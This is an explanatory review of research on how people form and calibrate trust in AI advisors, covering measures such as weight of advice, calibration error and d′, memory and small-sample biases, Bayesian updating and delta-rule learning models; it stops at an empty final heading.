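# How users form trust in AI advisors from a few memorable successes

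## Trust, reliance and what it means for them to track accuracy

Researchers in psychology, engineering and computer science study how people decide whether advice from an AI system is good enough to act on, and how well those decisions match the quality of the advice. For example, a woman asks a chatbot a hard question about the tax on a flat she has inherited abroad, and her accountant later confirms the answer. A month later, she asks the same chatbot whether she can take a common painkiller with her blood-pressure tablets, and she does what it recommends. The recommendation may well be right, but she has only one earlier success to go on, and it was on a tax question. She has not seen the chatbot's track record, meaning all its past successes and failures on a stated set of tasks, such as questions about drug interactions.

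Much of the vocabulary for such cases comes from research on operators who supervise machines. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) traces to this research the idea that trust can have a right level, which leads to the right amount of use. Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, collected failures caused by too much trust and too little. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted its autopilot and did not take over as it crashed the plane. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

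Psychologists, meanwhile, ran experiments on how people use advice from other people, often when estimating a number such as the distance between two cities. Studies of chatbot users draw on both traditions, but *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) points out that there is often no fixed right answer against which to score a generative system's output.

### How trust and reliance come apart

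Trust is a user's belief that an advisor's advice will be good enough to act on under uncertainty. Lee and See similarly define it as an attitude that the advisor will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person could lose something. Someone who can check an answer at a glance has little need for trust. Reliance is what the user does with the advice, such as accepting it, moving towards it or delegating the task. An observer can see reliance directly but has to ask users about their trust or infer it.

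Suppose the woman with the tablets trusts the chatbot, believing it is right about drugs 95% of the time. She may still ring a pharmacist rather than rely on it, because an error could put her in hospital and the call takes five minutes. Her neighbour has little trust in the chatbot and thinks it gets tax questions right about half the time, but he relies on it completely, copying its figure into the form because his return is due at midnight. Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (2025), allow for both patterns. High stakes can stop a trusting person from relying on a system, and time pressure or conformity can produce behaviour that only looks like trust. Users' opinions of their own ability also matter. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, cite a 1994 finding that operators left automation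 switched off when they trusted it less than they trusted themselves. An expert and a novice who trust a system equally may therefore use it very differently.

Authors differ in how they distinguish trust from reliance. Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of experimental economics, uses "trust in AI" to mean reliance under vulnerability and limited control. A result about trust in one paper can therefore be a result about reliance in another, so it helps to check what the researchers measured. Irlenbusch also warns that use or acceptance alone cannot show whether people rely on a system to the right degree. Similarly, Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that questionnaire ratings of trust do not necessarily show whether people rely on the right advice.

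### The judge-advisor experiment

In the standard laboratory method, a participant, whom researchers call the judge, gives a first answer alone, sees the advice, and then gives a final answer. Without the first answer as a baseline, a researcher who sees a judge agree with an AI system cannot tell whether the advice changed the judge's answer or the judge would have given the same answer anyway. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 collected a first answer.

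When the answers are numbers, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a judge first estimates the distance between two cities as 400 km, the advisor says 600 km, and the judge settles on 450 km. The weight of advice is (450 − 400) ÷ (600 − 400) = 50 ÷ 200 = 0.25, so the judge has moved a quarter of the way to the advisor's estimate. A value of 0 means the judge ignored the advice, and 1 means the judge adopted it fully. The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is zero.

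Weight of advice measures how much the judge relied on the advice, not whether that reliance was wise. The formula doesn't include the true distance, so the weight is 0.25 whatever that distance is. If the cities are 620 km apart, the judge moved in the right direction but should have moved much further. If they are 410 km apart, the judge's error grew from 10 km to 40 km.

The average weight of advice can also mislead. A mean of 0.5 could come from a group in which everyone moved halfway toward the advice, or from one in which half the people adopted it outright and the other half declined it. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues distinguished these responses in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, a meta-analysis presented in 2026 that covered more than 100,000 observations from 49 judge-advisor studies. Compromise was the most common response overall, but in some studies people declined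 advice more often than they compromised.

When a question has a few fixed answers, users can't move partway toward the system's answer, so researchers count how often they switch to it. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the switch fraction as the number of times the user changed to the system's answer, divided by the number of times the user and the system initially disagreed.

### Measuring whether trust tracks accuracy

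An accuracy record display, which shows how often the advisor has been right, might bring the user's trust closer to the advisor's accuracy in several respects, and each needs to be measured separately.

Trust is calibrated when it matches the advisor's actual accuracy. The simplest measure subtracts the advisor's actual accuracy from what the user believes it to be. A user who thinks a chatbot is right 90% of the time, when it is right 70% of the time, has a gap of +20 percentage points. *CRiDiT* (2026), which describes a system for monitoring trust during use, classifies a signed gap of this kind as over-trust if it is above a threshold, under-trust if it is equally far below zero, and well calibrated if it is anywhere between. Without information on how good the system is, researchers can't tell whether a rise in trust is an improvement. The survey *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations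 for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) excluded studies that compared trust with and without an explanation but had no information on the system's ability.

Comparing a user's average confidence with average accuracy can hide errors that cancel out. For example, a user might be 90% confident in each of 50 answers, of which 60% are right, and 50% confident in each of another 50, of which 80% are right. Average confidence and average accuracy are both 70%, but the user's confidence is off by 30 points in each group. The expected calibration error, which Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) used in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, detects such errors and would be 30 points here. It is calculated by sorting answers into groups by stated confidence, taking the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging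 these differences, weighted by group size.

Lee and See use the term "resolution" for how sensitive a user's trust is to differences in accuracy between advisors. One natural measure is the difference in trust divided by the difference in accuracy. If one chatbot is right 60% of the time and another 90%, and a user estimates their accuracy at 70% and 75%, the estimates differ by 5 points when the true difference is 30, a ratio of about 0.17. That user is nearly calibrated on average (72.5% against 75%) but would still be a poor judge of which chatbot to ask. A user who estimated 40% and 70% would recognize the full difference but underrate both chatbots by 20 points.

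Researchers can run the same test on reliance. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which covers 129 datasets and 17,296 people, found average shifts of 32%, 37% and 48% towards advisors whose descriptions suggested low, neutral and high quality. However, those descriptions may not have matched the advisors' real accuracy. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) is closer to the chatbot user's position because its experiments compare reliance on helpful, mixed and unhelpful advisors built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Lee and See extend the idea to the parts of a single system. Trust has high functional specificity when it follows the ability of each function separately. The woman in the example would then have one level of trust for tax and another for medicines.

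The remaining measure, discrimination, is the user's ability to accept right advice and reject wrong advice case by case. It can fail through over-reliance, measured as the share of wrong advice the user accepts, or under-reliance, measured as the share of right advice the user rejects. Researchers need both rates, since a user who rejects all advice has an over-reliance rate of zero. Yet of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, 13 measured over-reliance and only 8 measured under-reliance.

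These rates can mislead when the user would have given the same answer anyway. If the user's first answer, the advice and the final answer are all wrong, the usual scoring records over-reliance, although the advice may have changed nothing. Many experiments since 2023 therefore count only the cases in which either the user or the AI, but not both, was right at the start. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and right advice in which the user switched to the advice. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases with a right first answer and wrong advice in which the user kept the first answer.

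In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) report a study in which 223 dermatologists classified pictures of skin lesions as benign or malignant between June and September 2023. The dermatologists received AI advice whose correctness the researchers controlled. Doctors with a wrong first answer switched to right advice in 139 of 1,384 cases, a relative AI reliance of 10%. Doctors with a right first answer resisted wrong advice in 487 of 569 cases, a relative self-reliance of 85.6%. A doctor who ignored all advice would score 100% on self-reliance, so a high score does not by itself show that doctors could tell right advice from wrong. In these disagreements, the doctors switched slightly more often to wrong advice (14%) than to right advice (10%). By another measure in the same paper, reliance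 was slightly stronger on right advice, so the direction of the difference depends on the measure used.

Discrimination can also be expressed as one number. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) asked people to judge whether an AI system's answers were correct. They calculated d′ ("d-prime") from the hit rate, the share of right answers that people judged right, and the false-alarm rate, the share of wrong answers that people judged right. The formula is d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into units of the standard normal distribution. A d′ of zero means the person cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. When people state their confidence in each answer, Steyvers and colleagues use the chance that a randomly picked right answer received higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one. On that scale, 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect discrimination.

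Calibration can improve while discrimination stays the same. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 70 right. At first, its user believes it is right 90% of the time and accepts 90% of its answers, choosing which to reject on hunches unrelated to the errors. Rejecting an answer means giving the opposite one. The user then sees an accurate record of the chatbot's performance, corrects the belief to 70%, and accepts 70% of the answers, still choosing by hunch. The last row of the table adds a user who has the same correct belief and can also spot most of the errors.

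| User | Gap in believed accuracy | Right advice accepted (of 70) | Wrong advice accepted (of 30) | Under-reliance rate | Over-reliance rate | d′ | Final answers right (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the record | +20 points | 63 | 27 | 10% | 90% | 0 | 66 |
| After the record | 0 | 49 | 21 | 30% | 70% | 0 | 58 |
| Correct belief, spots errors | 0 | 63 | 9 | 10% | 30% | 1.8 | 84 |

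The record has made the user's trust perfectly calibrated and cut over-reliance from 90% to 70%, but under-reliance has tripled, the user is no better at telling good answers from bad, and the number of correct final answers has dropped from 66 to 58. A study that reported only the first two results would make the record look like a success. The user would have got 70 answers right by accepting everything. Calibrated trust at 70% does not justify rejecting 30% of the answers unless the user has some idea which ones are wrong.

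In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), and the effect of explanations on following the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. If most of an advisor's answers are right, users can raise their overall rate of appropriate reliance just by following all of its advice slightly more often.

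## What judging by memorable cases means and when it is a mistake

Suppose the woman with the tablets asks the chatbot 60 questions over the next year. When a friend asks whether it is any good, she mentions the tax answer that her accountant confirmed and the day it sent her to a museum that had closed. Both are salient cases, meaning successes or failures that attract more attention than an average one because they are surprising, severe, recent or impressive. Research on automation gives some idea of which errors stand out. According to *Learning From the Slips of Others*, operators notice when an autopilot does something they did not expect, or when a machine fails at a task they could easily do themselves. A machine's first failure also strongly influences how they deal with the machine afterwards.

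If the woman's trust depends on those two cases and hardly on the other 58, she may have forgotten most of the 58, or she may remember them well but think she can learn little about the chatbot from them. The table lists five hypotheses about why her trust depends on the two cases, with a result that would support each.

| Hypothesis | What the user does | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
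| Availability | Recalls striking cases more easily and takes that ease as a sign that such cases are common | After a delay, users recall more of the striking cases, and those with the most lopsided recall misjudge accuracy the most |
| Recency effect | Gives the latest outcomes more weight than earlier ones | The same hits and misses produce more trust when the hits come last |
| Overweighting of failures | Lowers trust after a miss by more than the miss warrants | Trust falls further than a calculation from the user's own starting belief allows |
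| Unequal informativeness | Treats some cases as better evidence of ability than others | Trust moves most after the cases that users rate as most revealing, even when they remember all cases equally well |
| Inferring too much from few cases | Treats a short record almost like a long one | Users trust an advisor nearly as much after 4 hits in 4 as after 40 in 40, with every case in view |

A rise in trust after the accountant's call would not distinguish between these hypotheses. The tax answer was memorable, recent and hard, and it was one of the few answers the woman had been able to check. Everything in the table except the overweighting of failures could explain the rise.

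### What comes to mind

Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. This usually works, because common events are easier to recall than rare ones. But other things also make an event easy to recall, and then people misjudge how common it is.

In one experiment, people listened to a list of 39 names, read out at one every two seconds. Each list contained 19 very famous people of one sex, such as Elizabeth Taylor, and 20 less famous people of the other. The 86 people asked to write down the names they could remember averaged 12.3 of the 19 famous names and 8.4 of the 20 others. Another 99 people judged whether the list contained more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. If a chatbot had 19 impressive successes and 20 forgettable failures, the same process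 would lead its user to believe that it was right more often than wrong.

The experiment has limits as a guide to trust. Different people did the recalling and the judging, so it cannot show whether those with the most lopsided memories made the worst judgements. Because the counts were 19 and 20, even a slight distortion could produce a wrong answer, so we cannot tell how large the distortion was from the fact that 80 of 99 people answered wrongly. Tversky and Kahneman also note that people are generally quite accurate about relative frequencies in long series of events, such as how often each of several coloured lights comes on. In another of their experiments, people overestimated how often they had heard related pairs of words like "knife" and "fork", but their estimates also rose with the real number of repetitions. Availability may therefore shift a user's estimate of an advisor's accuracy,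 while the estimate still depends partly on the advisor's real record.

A better-known version of the idea concerns forecasters. The mathematician John Allen Paulos named the Jeane Dixon effect after an American astrologer who became famous for forecasting in 1956 that a Democrat would win the 1960 presidential election and then be assassinated or die in office. St. Louis Public Radio's *Just how good are the odds-makers?* (2010) describes the effect as the tendency to remember accurate predictions and forget the others. Paulos (1989), an excerpt in *Books* from his book *Innumeracy*, describes it more broadly, to include any vivid, personal event that people remember and therefore think more common than it is. On the narrow version, we would expect users to overrate AI advisors, because they remember hits and forget misses. On the broad version, a vivid miss could dominate their judgment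 just as easily as a vivid hit.

Dixon's reputation may not have depended on people forgetting her failed predictions. Skeptical Inquirer (1983) checked 25 predictions that a group of psychics, including Dixon, had made for the period from 1979 to June 1982. One was correct and 19 were plainly wrong. Yet readers of the predictions had seen "past records" that credited the psychics with success more than two-thirds of the time. Readers who believed those records could have been misled even with perfect memories, because someone else had selected the cases.

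van Maanen, in *Letters from a clearvoyant*, retells a scam that Paulos imagined, which works the same way. A supposed investment adviser writes to 32,000 people, telling half that a stock will rise and half that it will fall, and then writes again only to those who received the correct prediction. If the adviser keeps splitting the list, 2,000 people will have seen four correct predictions out of four. A chatbot user who hears mainly about the answers that friends thought worth passing on is in a similar position. Such users would do well on a test of what they had seen, and that result would count against a memory explanation of their trust.

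### How to show that memory is responsible

Most experiments on trust in AI advisors don't give people time to forget. A participant sees some advice, learns whether it was right, and responds to the next piece of advice a minute later. This tests updating, which is how much each new outcome changes the person's trust or reliance. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, for example, participants discussed five reasoning questions with a language model and revised their answer after each conversation. When they were told the correct answer after the advice, they followed consistently right models 67% of the time and consistently wrong ones 21% of the time. These participants learned from the outcomes, but the figures don't show what they would have remembered a month later.

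An unusually large reaction to a striking outcome also doesn't establish that someone is judging by memorable cases. *An association between prediction errors and risk-seeking* considers two explanations for people's attraction to options that sometimes pay very well. Extreme payoffs may be more likely to enter memory, so people learn from them again when they replay past experiences. Or a big surprise may affect learning at the moment it happens, without any replay. Both can produce much the same choices, and the researchers' comparison favoured an account based on surprise. An impressive chatbot answer could likewise raise trust immediately, even if the user later forgot the answer.

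Studies of risky choice offer examples of how to test memory. In *Effects of Initial Experiences on Risky Choice*, participants learned what various options paid by choosing among them many times, then took memory tests. In every group, more people named the extreme payoff (0 or 80) as the first that came to mind, and almost every group also judged it more likely. *Memory and decision making interact to shape the value of unchosen options* also links memory to bias in individual participants. Its 235 participants took a surprise test on which paintings had appeared together earlier, and those who remembered better showed a stronger bias in their later choices. This is a correlation, so something else about the participants, such as how attentive they were, could have affected both memory and bias.

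People may also prefer what they remember for reasons unrelated to how good they think it is. *Cognitive and neural principles of a memory bias on preferential choices* reports experiments in which people tended to choose options they remembered better, and suggests that people dislike the uncertainty of options they barely remember. Someone might return to a familiar chatbot for this reason without believing it is more accurate than its rivals.

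A convincing experiment would give two groups AI advisors with the same accuracy, but make the successes striking for one group and the failures striking for the other. A week or more later, participants would estimate their advisor's accuracy before listing the cases they remembered, because listing cases first could change the estimate. The researchers could then remind half the participants of the cases they had left out. If the reminders brought the two groups' estimates together, memory would be the likely cause of the difference.

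There appears to be no study that tested users' recall of an AI advisor's hits and misses. The closest is *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), in which people came up with ideas and developed them, with or without AI, and later had to say where each idea came from. They were right 92.4% of the time when they had worked entirely without AI and 79.3% of the time when they had used it throughout. When they had used AI for the idea but developed it alone, they were right only 37.7% of the time. The study tested whether people remembered the source of ideas, not how accurate the AI was, but it suggests that users could also misremember an advisor's record by mistaking its good ideas for their own and so not counting them among its successes.

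### Reading too much into a short streak

A user who draws strong conclusions from a handful of cases can still be misled, even with perfect memory. The two psychologists who described availability had argued in 1971 that people expect even a small sample to resemble the population it comes from. They called this belief the law of small numbers and found it among experienced research psychologists judging the statistics of studies.

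The economists Matthew Rabin and Dimitri Vayanos used belief in the law of small numbers to explain why investors pay for fund managers who have had a few good years. Powdthavee and Riyanto (2014) explain in *Would you pay for transparently useless advice?* that a believer in the law underestimates how often an average manager will have a good run by luck, and so credits the run to skill. In an earlier model by Rabin, people expect chance to even itself out, as if they were drawing balls from an urn without putting them back. If the urn holds two heads and two tails, two heads in a row seem to have a probability of 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, when the real figure for a fair coin is 1/4. Someone who made this error about an advisor that was only guessing would treat two correct answers in a row as evidence of skill one and a half times as strong as it really is.

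Powdthavee and Riyanto tested whether people would pay for predictions of coin flips after seeing earlier predictions come true. They ran the experiment with 378 students, in Thailand in December 2011 and Singapore in March 2012. The students bet on five flips of coins they had brought themselves. For each round, they had a numbered envelope with a prediction inside, which they could pay 10 tokens to open before betting or open free after the flip. The researchers had divided the predictions between heads and tails, so about half the students saw a correct prediction in the first round, a quarter saw two in a row, and so on. Among students who had not bought the first prediction, about 9% paid for the next one after one correct prediction and 43% paid after four. Only about 1% to 4% paid after a mixture of correct and incorrect predictions. The 43% is a rough figure because only 23 students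 saw four correct predictions in a row.

The students had at most four outcomes to remember, so they were very unlikely to be relying on faulty memories. It is less clear whether they were reasoning badly. Someone certain that nobody can predict a coin toss should pay nothing for predictions, however many in a row have been correct. But the students did not know where the predictions came from, and some may have suspected that a trick made them accurate.

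Powdthavee, Riyanto and Zhang (2024) examined this possibility in *When Transparency Fails*, a study of 750 students in Singapore between September and November 2024. After four correct predictions, 36.3% of students in the original set-up paid for the last prediction, compared with 16% of those who had seen a diagram of how the researchers divided the predictions. The difference suggests that uncertainty about the method explained part of the demand, but only 44 students across four conditions saw four correct predictions. In another condition the fee went to charity, and 90% of students paid after four correct predictions. The researchers suggest that some hoped a good deed would prolong their luck, in which case payment is an imperfect sign of trust in the predictions.

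### How much a few outcomes should count

To say that someone has inferred too much, a researcher needs a standard for how much to infer. Bayes' rule provides one by combining what a person believed beforehand with how likely the outcomes were under each possibility. Suppose a user has no idea how accurate an advisor is and starts by treating every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After *h* hits in *n* independent answers, the average of the user's updated beliefs is

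estimated accuracy = (*h* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2)

Four correct answers out of four give an estimated accuracy of 5/6, or about 83%, while 40 out of 40 give 41/42, or about 98%. The estimate from the shorter record is also much less certain. After four correct answers, the probability that the advisor's true accuracy is below some value *p* is *p*⁵, which equals 5% when *p* is about 0.55. The user can therefore be 95% sure only that the advisor is right more than about 55% of the time. An advisor that answers yes-or-no questions by flipping a coin will get four in a row right one time in 16, so a user who tries 16 such advisors should expect one to have a perfect record.

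The starting belief can matter more than the streak. A second user might have good reason to expect about 90% accuracy, and be as confident of it as if they had already seen 18 hits in 20. Four more hits would bring that user's estimate to 22/24, or about 92%. The two users have seen the same four answers, but their estimates reasonably differ by nine points. If a participant in an experiment puts an advisor at 92% after four hits, researchers cannot tell from that number alone whether the participant believes in the law of small numbers or began with a high opinion of AI.

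Bayes' rule also shows that hits and misses need not count equally. Suppose a user knows that an advisor is right either 90% or 60% of the time, but not which. A 90% advisor is 1.5 times as likely as a 60% advisor to be right on a given question (0.9 ÷ 0.6), so each hit multiplies the odds that this is the better advisor by 1.5. A 90% advisor is only a quarter as likely to be wrong (0.1 ÷ 0.4), so each miss divides those odds by 4. If the odds start even, four hits raise them to about 5 to 1, and a single miss then cuts them to about 1.3 to 1. It takes about 3.4 hits to make up for one miss, because 1.5 to the power of 3.4 is about 4.

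A miss is the stronger evidence here because both possible advisors are usually right, so a right answer barely distinguishes them. If both were poor, right 40% and 10% of the time, the numbers would be reversed. Each hit would multiply the odds for the better one by 4, and each miss would divide them by only 1.5. In both cases, the rarer outcome is the stronger evidence. A user who reacts three times as strongly to a good chatbot's errors as to its successes may therefore be weighing the evidence correctly.

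### Failures, rare events and the latest outcomes

Some people turn against an algorithm after seeing it err, which researchers call algorithm aversion. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reports that decision makers often underestimate the reliability of imperfect automation, possibly because they expect it to be flawless. Overweighting failures would produce such underestimates, but so would careful reasoning from few cases, which makes it harder to show that people overweight failures. For example, a user who starts from a uniform prior and sees a 90% reliable system get 9 answers out of 10 right should estimate its accuracy at 10/12, or 83%.

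Errors that seem more noticeable do not always reduce trust more. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* varied how many of an automated target-recognition system's errors were false alarms and how many were missed targets, while keeping its overall reliability the same. The researchers expected more false alarms to lower participants' trust, since false alarms may attract more attention, but trust did not differ. This is evidence against the idea that the most salient errors determine trust, unless participants found both kinds of error equally noticeable.

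Severe failures also tend to be rare, and people who learn from experience are known to act as if rare outcomes were rarer than they are. They are also known to give extreme outcomes too much weight. *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* studied these biases together and found that they partly offset each other when an outcome was both rare and extreme, but rarity had a considerably larger effect. One possible explanation is that people rely on small samples that often contain no example of the rare event. If a chatbot makes a dangerous error in 1 answer out of 50, a user who has asked 20 questions has a 67% chance of never having seen one. On this evidence, many users will worry too little about a severe failure, and the few who have met one may worry too much.

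Findings on the order of outcomes are also mixed. The first-failure effect in the automation literature means an early case can have a lasting influence. Yet in *Effects of Initial Experiences on Risky Choice*, people who had many early wins with a risky option were no more likely to choose it later, once the researchers had evened out the probabilities. That result fits a recency effect, but it also fits a learner who gave every outcome equal weight and had seen enough new ones to offset the early wins. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to give people the same outcomes in different orders.

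### When unequal weights are right

Older outcomes become much weaker evidence when the advisor itself changes. Suppose a chatbot got 30 of 50 answers right before its provider replaced the underlying model, and has got 9 of 10 right since. Its overall record is 39 of 60, or 65%. A user who ignored the outcomes from before the change and started again from a uniform prior would estimate 83%, which is much closer to the truth if the new model is right 90% of the time. But if the provider had changed nothing, the same user would have thrown away 50 useful outcomes because of a lucky run. An advisor that is right 60% of the time gets at least 9 of 10 answers right in about 5% of runs of that length, so an attentive user will occasionally see one.

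Errors also differ in cost, and a costly error can properly affect what a user does even if it reveals nothing new about how often the advisor is wrong. If checking always turns up the right answer, it makes sense to accept advice unchecked only when

probability that the advice is right > 1 − (cost of checking ÷ cost of an error)

Suppose the woman values the time for a call to her pharmacist at £5. If a wrong answer would cost her £50, she should skip the call only when she is more than 90% sure of the chatbot. If it would cost her £5,000, she needs to be more than 99.9% sure. A story about someone put in hospital by a chatbot's advice may remind her how high the stakes are, which is a good reason to call more often. She would be mistaken only if she concluded from the severity of that one error that errors were common. Researchers can tell the two responses apart by asking her how often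 she thinks the chatbot is right, and then whether she would act on its advice in a particular case.

Some cases can also be more informative than others. A slip in simple arithmetic may deserve more weight than a slip in tax law, because the task is easier. Relevance to the next question matters too, and an answer about inheritance tax is weak evidence about painkillers. Bayes' rule as applied above also assumes that outcomes are independent. Ten right answers to nearly identical questions about one tax form are closer to one success than to ten, so a user can give them little weight without ignoring the record.

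Researchers can rule out these justifications in an experiment by keeping the advisor and its accuracy fixed, drawing hits and misses from questions of equal difficulty and stakes, and telling participants about these controls. They would then vary only how striking the cases are, for instance by attaching a vivid story to some of them, and ask participants how many of the advisor's next 50 answers will be right. If people who saw vivid hits predicted more right answers than people who saw vivid misses, the difference would be a mistake.

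## How people build a running estimate of an advisor's accuracy

A user can track an advisor's accuracy without remembering any individual case. Suppose the woman with the tablets keeps a single estimate of how often the chatbot is right, and adjusts it whenever she finds out whether an answer was correct. A year later she may have forgotten every answer, including the one about tax, but her estimate will still reflect those results. Its accuracy will depend on how much she adjusted it each time.

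### The delta rule

Psychologists often describe this kind of learning with the delta rule:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. The difference in brackets is the prediction error. The learning rate, between 0 and 1, is the share of that error the person corrects. Suppose the woman's estimate is 0.80 and her learning rate is 0.2. A miss would lower her estimate to 0.80 + 0.2 × (0 − 0.80) = 0.64, and a hit would raise it to 0.80 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.80) = 0.84.

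The miss moves her estimate four times as far as a hit would, even though the learning rate is the same, because the miss is further from what she expected. Her estimate then needs three hits in a row to rise back above its starting point, going to 0.71, 0.77 and 0.82.

The delta rule also produces a recency effect. In a plain average of 20 outcomes, each outcome counts for 5%. With a learning rate of 0.2, the latest outcome counts for 20%, the one before it for 16%, and the one before that for 12.8%. The last five outcomes make up 67% of the estimate, compared with 25% in the plain average, and the oldest of the 20 makes up only 0.3%.

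The order of hits and misses can therefore matter a great deal. Suppose a user starts with an estimate of 80% and a learning rate of 0.2, then sees an advisor get 16 answers right and 4 wrong. The user's final estimate is 98% if the four misses come first and 41% if they come last. The plain average is 80% in both cases, and the Bayesian estimate in the previous section would not depend on order either.

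A plain average is equivalent to a delta rule whose learning rate shrinks. The tenth outcome moves the average by a tenth of the prediction error, and the hundredth by a hundredth. The recency effect comes from a learning rate that stays the same however much the user has seen. With a fixed rate, the estimate never settles, even when the advisor's accuracy is stable. If the advisor is always 80% accurate and the user's rate is 0.2, the estimate typically strays about 13 percentage points to either side of the true accuracy.

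The delta rule helps when the advisor's accuracy changes. Suppose an advisor that has been right in 38 of 40 answers becomes right only 55% of the time. After ten more answers, a user who averages all 50 would, on average, estimate its accuracy at 87%, while one who started from an estimate of 95% and applied the delta rule with a rate of 0.2 would estimate about 59%.

### A fast learner and a slow one

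No single learning rate suits both situations, so the two-kernel delta rule uses two. In this model, a person keeps one estimate with a low learning rate and another with a high rate, and normally reports the slow one. When the two differ by more than some threshold, which suggests that the advisor may have changed, the person reports the fast one instead.

Suppose, for illustration, that both estimates start at 0.80, the slow rate is 0.05, the fast rate is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.30. After a miss, the slow estimate is 0.76 and the fast one is 0.40. They differ by 0.36, which is above the threshold, so the person reports the fast estimate, 40%. If the next answer is a hit, the slow estimate rises to 0.77 and the fast one to 0.70. The gap is now below the threshold, so the person goes back to the slow estimate and reports 77%. If the next answer is instead another miss, the fast estimate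 falls to 0.20 and the person reports 20%.

One error can cause a sharp drop in trust that disappears after the next success. A researcher who asked for an estimate right after the error would conclude that the user judges by salient cases, while one who asked an answer later would find hardly any effect.

### Tracking an aid that classifies ships

The best evidence on these models comes from experiments with a simulated decision aid. In *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability*, Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues (2022) asked undergraduates at the University of Western Australia to classify vessels on a sea chart by type, such as cargo ship, with automated advice. For each vessel, participants gave their own answer and their confidence in it, saw the aid's recommendation, and accepted or rejected it. They then learned the correct answer and estimated the probability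 that the aid's next classification would be right.

The researchers fixed the number of hits and misses in advance and did not warn participants when the aid's accuracy changed. In one experiment of 160 classifications, the aid was either 75% accurate throughout or alternated between 95% and 55% every 40 classifications. In another, its accuracy began at 90%, fell to 70%, 50% or 30% for 40 classifications, and then returned to 90% for the last 80. In a companion experiment by the same team, the aid was 90% or 60% accurate for the first 40 classifications and 75% accurate for the remaining 80.

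Participants' estimates moved towards the aid's real accuracy but lagged behind it and did not fully catch up. They also depended heavily on whether the aid had just been right or wrong. This recency effect had little justification from one vessel to the next, because each small block contained a set number of misses, which made the aid slightly more likely than usual to be right after a miss. But the aid's accuracy did change in most conditions, so it made sense to give recent outcomes some extra weight.

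Hutchinson and colleagues also found that a period of low accuracy held estimates down even after the aid had become accurate again. A single delta rule with a learning rate of 0.2 cannot easily explain this, since it would give everything before the last 20 outcomes a combined weight of about 1%. A slower rate of 0.02 could, because a fifth of the drop in the estimate would remain after 80 further outcomes. The recency effect and the lasting drop can therefore coexist in the same person, and a two-kernel model allows for both.

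A 2024 reanalysis of all three experiments tested this idea by fitting eight models to each person's series of judgements and penalising models with more adjustable parameters. It covered 240 participants in eight conditions, after excluding 20 people who did not seem to take the estimates seriously. The two-kernel delta rule did best in seven conditions and came second in the other because of one unusual participant. The ordinary delta rule also did fairly well, but a learning rate low enough to fit the long-run changes made it react too little to the latest outcome, and a higher rate worsened the long-run fit.

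People differed widely in ways the group result doesn't show. For 83% of participants, the data clearly favoured one model. The table shows the share of those participants for whom each model was favoured, given as a range because the shares varied by condition.

| Model | How the person arrives at an estimate | Share of participants, lowest to highest condition |
|---|---|---|
| Delta rule, ordinary or two-kernel | Corrects part of each prediction error | 26–61% |
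| Memory sampling that favours recent cases | Recalls one past outcome, most likely a recent one, or switches between the latest outcome and the average of all | 0–43% |
| Step changes | Keeps the same estimate until the evidence against it is strong, then changes it at once | 9–37% |
| No learning | Gives the same estimate throughout, apart from random variation | 7–47% |
| Equal-weight Bayesian | Starts with a prior belief and counts every outcome equally | 0–9% |
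| Pattern matching | Recalls what happened after earlier runs of hits and misses like the latest one | 0–4% |

Very few people weighed all of the aid's past results equally, as they should if they believed that its accuracy was constant. Some of the people who did not learn at all may have had a fixed opinion of the aid, but others may just not have bothered with the question. The response slider reset to 50% before each judgement, which could have pulled answers towards the middle.

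Memory-sampling models, in which people judge by recalling past outcomes, are relevant to whether users judge by memorable cases. Someone who recalls one recent outcome at random will give erratic estimates, but averaged over many judgements, those estimates will look much like those produced by a delta rule. If the person recalls and averages many outcomes, the two models become practically the same. A recency effect in trust therefore cannot show whether users remember cases or keep only a running estimate. Telling the models apart here required a detailed analysis of individual sequences, which favoured the delta rule, although memory sampling fitted better for a substantial minority in some conditions.

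A user's estimate of an advisor's accuracy does not by itself determine whether the user accepts its advice. Participants accepted more advice when they thought the aid was more accurate than they were, but after a period of low accuracy, their estimates and acceptance rates diverged. *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations* (2025), a more recent study of AI advice on spotting deepfakes, used computational modelling and similarly found that participants' willingness to agree with the AI varied with their trust, which depended on how able they expected it to be. Whether the advice came before or after the participant's first evaluation made no difference to performance.

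### When the failures come last

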